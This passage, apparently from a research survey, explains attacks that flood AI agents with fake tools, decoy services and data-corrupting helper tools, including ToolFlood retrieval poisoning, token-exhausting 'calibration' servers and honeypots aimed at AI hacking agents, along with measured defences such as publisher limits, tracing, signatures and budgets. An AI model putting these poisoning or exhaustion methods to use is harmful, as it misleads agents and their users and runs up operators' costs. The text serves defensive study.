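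The gap in similarity between fake and real tools is realistic, because an attacker can write descriptions to match what users ask, while real developers write them to explain what a tool does. In the experiments, the closest real tool had an average similarity of 0.46 to 0.64 to the test questions, depending on the task, while the attack aimed for fakes with a similarity of at least 0.70 to its sample questions.

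The fakes also have to vary, because users word their requests in many ways. The attack uses a language model to write many candidates, each suited to several sample questions. It then keeps a small set, chosen so that as many questions as possible have at least *k* fakes near them.

Jawad and Brunel tested this on ToolBench, a catalogue of 11,759 real tools, with ten kinds of task such as checking air quality or validating email addresses. They built the attack for each task from 100 sample questions and tested it on 50 others. It added 145 fakes on average, equal to 1.2% of the number of real tools. Fakes filled all five places in the list given to the agent for 91% of the test questions, and the agent chose a fake for about 95%. The results for GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini were within two percentage points of each other, since even a better model can choose only from the tools on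 its list.

The 145 fake tools covered only one kind of task. At the same rate, an attacker would need about 1,450 to hide the real tools for all ten kinds, unless some fakes worked for more than one.

Adding large numbers of untargeted fake tools had almost no effect. When the researchers added 200 fakes that didn't target any particular questions, agents chose one at most 1% of the time. Even in a smaller catalogue, where the fakes outnumbered the 199 real tools, the rate stayed below 5%. A port scan is different because it normally returns every entry, so a fake doesn't have to match a request to reach the agent.

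The researchers also adapted *PoisonedRAG*, writing each fake tool for a single question. With ten fakes, this version filled the whole list for 38% of questions. ToolFlood, whose fakes each served several questions, did so for 61%.

An attack can succeed without filling the agent's whole tool list. With only five fake tools, ToolFlood filled the list for 31% of questions, but the agent chose a fake for 64%. Showing the agent more tools helped somewhat. When the attack was designed for a list of five and the system showed ten, the share of lists filled entirely with fakes fell from 82% to 52%, but the agent still chose a fake 80% of the time.

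The figures for smaller attacks are less consistent. With 30 fakes on ToolBench, the fakes filled the list for 84% to 88% of questions in one set of results, but for an average of 41% in the task-by-task figures. The agent chose a fake at least 90% of the time in the first set and 79% of the time in the second.

Jawad and Brunel then tested six defences separately against 100 fakes, with GPT-4o choosing the tool.

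| Defence | Agent chose a fake | Fakes filled all five places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt-injection detector | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Keyword search combined with embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing tools that closely resemble a higher-ranked one | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Reranking for variety | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

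The injection detector made no difference because these fakes again contained no instructions. Deduplication often brought a real tool back into the list, but the agent usually still picked a fake. Reranking for variety worked better, partly because it considered the 50 closest tools and so could bring in real ones from below the top five.

The two strongest defences depended on knowing who had published each tool. The reputation test gave every real tool a score of 1 and every fake 0.3, which assumes the system can already tell trustworthy publishers from untrustworthy ones. The limit of two tools per publisher worked because all the fakes came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill five places again, so the limit is useful only if new identities are expensive or hard to obtain. Many public catalogues require only a free account or a cheap web domain, but flooding a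 company's vetted catalogue would be harder.

### Corrupted results passed between tools

A single fake tool can also do damage by altering the data that passes between real ones. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues studied fake tools that are presented as helpers for popular ones, for example to prepare a tool's input or check its output. An agent that uses the real tool may then run the helper just before or after it. In one demonstration, a fake tool for checking financial data raised a reported share price by 10%, and the agent passed the false price on to the user.

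The researchers ran automated tests on 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building agents. They got a fake helper to run alongside 50 of the tools and corrupted the input or output of 45. A tool counted as vulnerable if at least one of five attempts worked, so these totals don't show how often the attack worked. In a later test on ten of the vulnerable tools, corruption succeeded 18% of the time when the helper ran before the real tool and 41% when it ran after.

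Four existing defences made no clear difference. With each in place, the rates were 11% to 20% for helpers that ran before the real tool and 29% to 47% for those that ran after it. Li and colleagues explain that such defences check for instructions or results that don't fit the task, but a helper's output looks like a normal part of it.

More capable agents may be easier to fool in this way. Helpers designed to run before the real tool did so 75% of the time with GPT-4o, 58% with gpt-oss-120b and 26% with Llama 4 Scout. Llama 4 Scout, the smallest of the three, often failed to identify that one tool was meant to prepare the input for another. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

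This attack needs only one fake tool, which can with a single change corrupt every result that follows. In one run, the fake tool changed a request about Netflix into one about Nike, which would lead a financial tool to return accurate data for the wrong company. If the fake tool rewords a web search, the agent may receive a full page of genuine results that answer a different question. Checking that each result is real would not reveal the problem, so the agent also has to check that the search matches the user's request.

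## What lets an agent find the real items, and at what cost?

When nothing in a list distinguishes the real entries from the fakes, an agent has to test entries until it finds a real one. The work this takes depends on how many tests it runs and how many tokens each one uses. Most countermeasures reduce this work or keep the search from filling the context window, and only a few provide evidence about which entries are real.

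### The price of a search

Suppose a list of N entries in random order includes k real ones. The real entries split the fakes into k + 1 groups: those before the first real entry, those between one real entry and the next, and those after the last. On average these groups are the same size, so (N − k)/(k + 1) fakes come before the first real entry. Its expected position is one more than that:

(N + 1)/(k + 1)

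In the running example, the agent needs an average of 3,004/4, or 751, checks to find the first real service. If each check uses 2,000 tokens for the tool call, the result and the model's reasoning, the agent uses about 1.5 million tokens to get there. Finding all three real services takes an average of 2,253 checks and 4.5 million tokens.

Wang and colleagues' AgentSnare paper lists prices of $2 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. At those rates, finding the first real service would cost $3 to $15, counting every token as input.

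| How the agent searches | Average checks to the first real service | Tokens spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, 2,000 tokens a check | 751 | 1.5 million |
| Random order, 200 tokens a check | 751 | 150,000 |
| After a filter that is right 95% of the time, 2,000 tokens a check | 40 | 80,000 |
| After the same filter, 200 tokens a check | 40 | 8,000 |
| Every fake ranked above the real services, 2,000 tokens a check | 3,001 | 6 million |

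A model that filters the listing by judging every entry has to read all of it at least once, which takes 120,000 tokens, more than the 40 checks that follow use. The last row shows the risk of ranking entries by how attractive they look, since a defender can make the fakes look better than the real services.

An agent can also check items in two stages. If a 200-token test exposes 90% of the fakes and the agent runs the full 2,000-token check only on the remaining items, it uses an average of 400 tokens per fake. The search then takes about 300,000 tokens, a fifth of the original total.

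All these totals leave out the text the program resends on every turn. If the 120,000-token listing stays in the conversation during all 751 checks, the model processes another 90 million tokens, 60 times as many as the checks use. Providers usually discount repeated text, but even at a tenth of the normal price, the listing would cost more than the checks.

### What a fake costs its maker

A fake entry in the running example is about 40 tokens long, so a language model can write 3,000 of them in about 120,000 output tokens. That costs $1.20 with Sol and $6 with Astra, and output costs five times as much as input for both GPT-6 models. A template program such as Portspoof makes fakes for almost nothing.

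Under the search formula, one more fake raises the expected number of checks by 1/(k + 1), or a quarter of a check when there are three real services. If each check takes 2,000 tokens, a fake that the forger writes in 40 tokens makes the agent use another 500 on average. The agent uses 12.5 times as many tokens as the forger but spends only 2.5 times as much money, because the forger pays the higher price for output tokens.

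The forger loses this advantage if a check takes fewer than 800 tokens, because writing an extra fake then takes more tokens than it adds to one agent's search. At 200 tokens a check, the forger uses four times as many tokens as the agent for each extra fake. But the forger writes the fakes only once, and they can delay every agent that scans the network.

Checks that go beyond reading the list, such as connecting to an item on it, make more work for the forger as well as the agent. A fake line in a scan takes 40 tokens, but a fake database that accepts a login and answers queries needs software behind it and perhaps a model to write the replies.

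### Saving space

Developers can keep large volumes of fabricated tool output from filling the context window in several ways. The table lists these alongside methods that trace or test the information itself.

| Countermeasure | Main benefit | Can it show that an entry is real? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output in a file, searched with code | Saves space | Only if the code also tests the entry |
| Isolated worker that returns fixed fields | Saves space and leaves little room for hidden commands | Only if a field records a test |
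| Compact notes for a fresh agent | Saves space | No |
| Tracing an answer to the text behind it | Finds what misled the model | No |
| Records of origin | Exclude unknown publishers | Only if the publisher is reliable |
| Tests that are expensive to fake | Separate real entries from fakes | Yes, until passing becomes cheap |

The simplest way to save context space is to write the scan to a file and let the agent search it with code. If the scan lists 200 fake PostgreSQL databases and one real one, a search for "PostgreSQL" returns 201 entries, which take about 8,000 tokens instead of 120,000 for the whole scan. The agent still can't tell from the search which entry is real, so it would need 101 checks on average to reach the real database.

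TokenFuzz's *Cost Model*, the documentation of a tool for long AI-run audits, warns that an agent can turn a $20 session into a $200 one by putting raw logs into its context, without finding anything more. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

Code helps much more when it runs the tests too. A script could try to open a database session with all 3,003 services and return only those that respond correctly. The model would use tokens only to write the script and read a short result, so each check would add close to zero tokens. Varying the fakes' names and versions wouldn't help hide them, because the test doesn't depend on wording. However, a hacking agent that contacts every service would set off any alarm attached to a decoy.

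An isolated worker reads the raw output in its own context window and returns a short form, with fields such as address, port and product, to the agent that makes the decisions. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar form to pass results from one step of a task to the next. Ordinary code fills in the fields, so the transfer needs no model-written summary. If the required information exceeds the length limit, the program rejects the transfer or follows a set procedure for exceptions, so it doesn't silently drop a permission or an unfinished duty.

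Fixed fields keep out long passages of irrelevant text, but an invented PostgreSQL server fits the form as well as a real one. If the form has room for only 30 services, the worker must also choose which to list, like the summariser described earlier, and will probably leave out all three real ones. A field such as "login completed" would be more useful if code fills it in after an actual login attempt.

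### Handing notes to a fresh agent

*Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to clear a hacking agent's context in the middle of an attack. In the system, called CHAP, a separate model call turns the agent's history into compact notes on the network, the current position, open sessions and everything tried so far. A new agent then starts with only its standard instructions and the notes from all earlier agents.

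The agent can request a handover when it reaches a natural break or gets stuck. CHAP also forces one when the context passes 30,000 tokens, far below the 400,000-token limit of GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the model used. The scan in the running example would trigger a handover immediately.

The researchers ran the agent twice on 11 practice machines, with and without CHAP.

| | Without CHAP | With CHAP |
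|---|---|---|
| Machines broken into per run | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) |
| Machines broken into in at least one of two runs | 5 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Average model cost per attempt | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average cost of a successful attempt | $0.27 | $0.37 |
| Average cost of a failed attempt | $1.31 | $0.86 |

The improvement in success is one machine per run, which could easily be chance. The 32.4% saving is more convincing, although it came entirely from failed attempts. Successful attempts needed about 20 more commands on average with CHAP, and Vangeli and colleagues suggest that each new agent had to reorient itself after losing details from the full history.

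The CHAP tests didn't flood the agent with fakes or compare CHAP with ordinary summaries. In a flooded network, CHAP's list of attempts could stop a new agent from testing the same fakes again, which matters in a search of 751 checks. But the notes can also pass on a mistake. If one agent records an invented server as a promising lead, the next agent sees that note but not the scan that would show how many similar servers there were.

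### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Tracing methods start from the model's answer and look for the text that led to it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, describe one that narrows the search by repeatedly dividing the context:

1. The program splits the context into groups of passages, at most twice as many groups as the number of passages it wants to find, K.
2. It gives the model different combinations of groups and measures how much each group raises the probability of the original answer.
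3. It keeps the K groups with the most influence and discards the others.
4. It divides the remaining groups in half and repeats the process until each contains one passage.

Testing groups in combination matters because two passages can mislead a model together when neither would alone. For example, one might give Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea", and the other might instruct the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. In tests with such pairs, TracLLM found 91% to 95% of the planted passages, compared with 14% to 36% for a method that scored each passage separately.

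In the main test on poisoned document collections, the attack added five false passages to the collection, and the model read 50 retrieved passages for each question. TracLLM selected five passages, which included 79% to 89% of the false ones, depending on the dataset, and took 96 to 144 seconds per answer. On much longer documents with hidden instructions, it took about six to eleven minutes per answer on a server with four high-end graphics processors.

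Removing the selected passages usually stopped the attack. With three false passages per question, removal cut the attack's success rate on one dataset from 50% to 7%. Without any attack, the model gave the same wrong answers 5% of the time. *AttnTrace* (2025) instead uses the model's attention weights to trace an answer, and reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

TracLLM can be used to find misleading passages only after someone has established that the answer is wrong. If the answer were correct, the same procedure would find the passages that support it, so a passage's influence on the answer isn't evidence that the passage is false. A company could use the method after a failure to find which log entry misled its agent, but it can't help an agent choose which of 3,003 services to try first.

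The method also has more difficulty with large numbers of fakes. Its theoretical guarantee requires K to be at least as large as the number of passages responsible for the answer. With ten planted instructions, the researchers removed five passages at a time and repeated the search until the answer changed, which took about two rounds. If hundreds of different fakes each supported the same false conclusion, the method would need many more rounds or a much larger K.

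### Who wrote it, and can anyone verify it?

A record of origin identifies who published an entry and can show whether anyone has changed it since. A forger can't get past such a record by varying the wording of fake entries. If a company's agent accepts tools only from 20 approved publishers, 3,000 invented tools from unknown accounts never reach its list. Publisher-based limits were also the strongest defences against the ToolFlood attack.

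An item's origin is still only indirect evidence that it is true. An approved publisher can make a mistake or lose control of its account, and a genuine Reddit page can contain a false comment. A hacking agent already knows that every entry came from the target's network, so even a perfect record of origin would give it no new information.

An agent can get more direct evidence from a source the forger doesn't control. In Chen and colleagues' system, a trusted program checks the business's own records before accepting a step as complete. If a tool reports cancelling an order, the program looks up the order instead of relying on the report. A company can do this for its own orders and accounts, but a research agent reading about an unfamiliar subject may have no authoritative record to consult.

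An agent can also test a service by asking for something a forger can't easily produce, such as a digital signature. The agent sends a random number, the service signs it with a private key, and the agent verifies the signature with a matching public key that it already trusts. Fakes without the private key all fail, however many there are and however they are worded. The check takes a fraction of a second.

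Signatures don't help an intruder tell decoys from real machines, because the network's owner controls the keys for both. The intruder has to look for something the owner is unwilling to give a decoy, such as genuine customer data or the ability to send traffic out of the network. Xie and colleagues' outgoing-data check relied on such a restriction.

Many easier tests stop being useful as decoys improve. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 ordinary commands on the honeypot Cowrie. Cowrie had no answer to several of them, and a request for a compiler's version returned an unfinished line of Cowrie's own code. Adding a local language model fixed these faults. At first, some models revealed the decoy by printing their reasoning, such as a line beginning "The user wants to", but changing the prompt and filtering the output largely removed that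 problem.

Two other tests, repeating a question and checking for slow replies, may catch older decoys but miss AgentSnare. AgentSnare keeps a record of its earlier answers, which makes repeated questions less useful, and its median response time was only about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attackers at once.

### The 658-fold cost increase

Fake or malicious tool output can also increase an agent's bill without changing its answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 658-fold increase in the cost of a query, which Chen and colleagues cite.

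In that attack, the agent uses a malicious tool server that works like a normal one but requires a long "calibration" procedure. The agent must write out a complete list of numbers in each call. The server requests another round if the list is correct, or a new attempt if the agent shortens it. After a set number of rounds, it returns the correct result. Because the server gives the agent instructions, this is closer to prompt injection than to a flood of false facts. It also makes the agent waste tokens on writing rather than on reading, as a flooded scan does.

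The 658-fold figure comes from one model, Mistral Large, on one of two sets of tasks. It wrote an average of 87 tokens per query normally and 57,255 under attack. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, the cost per query would rise from less than half a cent to $2.86. The ratio is so high largely because the model's normal replies were very short. Seed-32B wrote more under attack, 90,298 tokens, but this was only a 95-fold increase because it normally wrote 950. The smallest increase among the 12 combinations of model and task set was about 66-fold.

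Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tried the same kind of procedure in OpenClaw, a working agent system, with real billing. Median input tokens rose 2.7-fold to 16.4-fold across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One of the two studies counted output, while the other counted cumulative input. A full agent also starts from a higher baseline, because its program sends long instructions and tool descriptions even for an ordinary request. Some agents in OpenClaw wrote a short script to generate the list of numbers instead of producing it token by token. The 658-fold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much the bill would probably rise for an agent that can run code.

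In the simulator, two safety classifiers and a prompt that asked the model to monitor itself each flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs. A limit on tokens or tool calls capped how much the attack could use, but for most models the attack usually still worked and used up much of what the limit allowed.

### A budget that retries cannot renew

Microsoft's *TokenOps* applies a spending limit to an agent's whole run. It adds up the cost so far and can stop the agent before its next action, whereas a limit on each request would let a long series of small requests through.

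*Bounded Autonomy* combines such a limit with checks on progress:

1. Before the agent starts, a trusted program divides the task into fixed steps, and the agent can't add more.
2. Each step receives one token budget, based on how much similar tasks used in normal runs. Retrying or changing the plan doesn't renew it.
3. Before every model call, the program reserves the most that the call could cost. It refuses the call if the budget is too small.
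4. The program unlocks the next step only after it has verified the current one in the business's own records.
5. If a step runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the agent may get another attempt from a recovery fund shared by the whole task. The fund never refills.

Since no call can use more than its reservation, the total can't exceed the limit for the run. This holds only if the token counts are accurate and the agent can't bypass the program.

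Chen and colleagues tested the system on customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and telecoms. They compared it with an agent that followed the same steps without the budgets and checks. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | With the defence | Task success without and with the defence |
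|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| Up to four 128 KiB blocks of text that stay in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One tool output with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The defence saved 76.9% of the tokens when the attacker sent one oversized result, but only 5.1% when the attacker sent false errors, because the errors hadn't raised the undefended agent's token use much. Their main effect was on the agent's success rate, which fell from 76% to 43% without the defence.

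The defended agent completed 64% of tasks with the recovery fund and 23% without it, averaged over all intensities of the oversized-output attack. A strict budget alone would have saved money mostly by letting the attacker stop the task. Even with the fund, the agent did worse under attack than in normal conditions.

The oversized results contained repetitive padding, which a program can discard with little risk. A size limit would also hold back 3,000 varied fakes, because it doesn't depend on wording, but it could remove the real entries too. If a program kept only the first quarter of the listing in the running example, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the three real services survived, and a less than 2% chance that all three did.

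### What each side pays

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose judging a decoy by its *Deception Exchange Rate*, the effort it costs attackers divided by what it costs the defender:

DER = Σ wᵢBᵢ / C

Here Bᵢ is the effort of attacker i, wᵢ is how much that attacker matters to the defender, and C is the defender's total cost. The defender can measure most of C directly, including computing, storage and staff time. Bᵢ is a score based on signs of effort, such as the time the attacker spends in the decoy and the number of commands it sends. Both sides of the ratio use adjusted scores, so the ratio can rank decoys but doesn't show how many dollars an attacker loses per dollar the defender spends.

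So far the researchers have measured token use only for the defender. Their first version used about 13,100 tokens per session. They cut this by 63%, to about 4,900, by letting ordinary code answer familiar commands, saving earlier replies for reuse and shortening the prompts.

AgentSnare's sessions are longer and use about 134,000 tokens per task. According to Wang and colleagues, each task would cost the defender $0.72 with GPT-6 Sol or $3.61 with GPT-6 Astra, and 32 simultaneous attackers could cost $81 to $485 an hour. Their small model runs on the defender's hardware and has no fee per token, but the defender pays for a graphics card and electricity.

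These costs are high compared with those of a static list of fakes. An attacker with 200 tool calls uses about 100 of them on AgentSnare's decoy. At 2,000 tokens a call, that is 200,000 tokens, about one and a half times what the defender uses. The attacker's real bill would be higher because each call resends the conversation, but the forger still loses much of its 12.5-fold advantage in the running example. The forger can regain some of it by running a small model locally.

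Tracebit avoids this expense by using traps that need no model to operate. Six attacking models spent an average of $1.33 per completed objective without the traps. They spent $31.10 per objective with all nine techniques in place, including the cost of runs that achieved nothing. Tracebit left out the seventh model because its cost records were incomplete.

Most of this 23-fold increase came from agents failing more often. Spending per run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model, while the average number of objectives completed per run across all seven models fell from 2.48 to 0.23. For Astra, average spending per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77 and completed objectives fell from 2.4 to 1.1, so the cost per objective rose from about $2.30 to about $20. Tracebit's comparison doesn't include the cost of designing the traps or keeping them effective, which the company says requires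 constant testing.

Whether such an increase deters anyone depends on the value of the target. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues write the attacker's expected gain as

U = pqV − C

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, q is how genuine and useful the attacker expects the prize to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V is what the prize is worth to the attacker. In this formula, C is the attacker's cost. For stolen records worth $10,000, a 10% chance of success and a q of 0.5, pqV is $500. An extra $30 would hardly matter to that attacker, but it could make an automated attack on thousands of low-value targets unprofitable.

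Decoys can also lower p and q. An intruder that expects most databases on a network to be fake has less reason to attack and less confidence in what it steals. For a well-funded attacker, this doubt and the lost time may matter far more than the cost of tokens.
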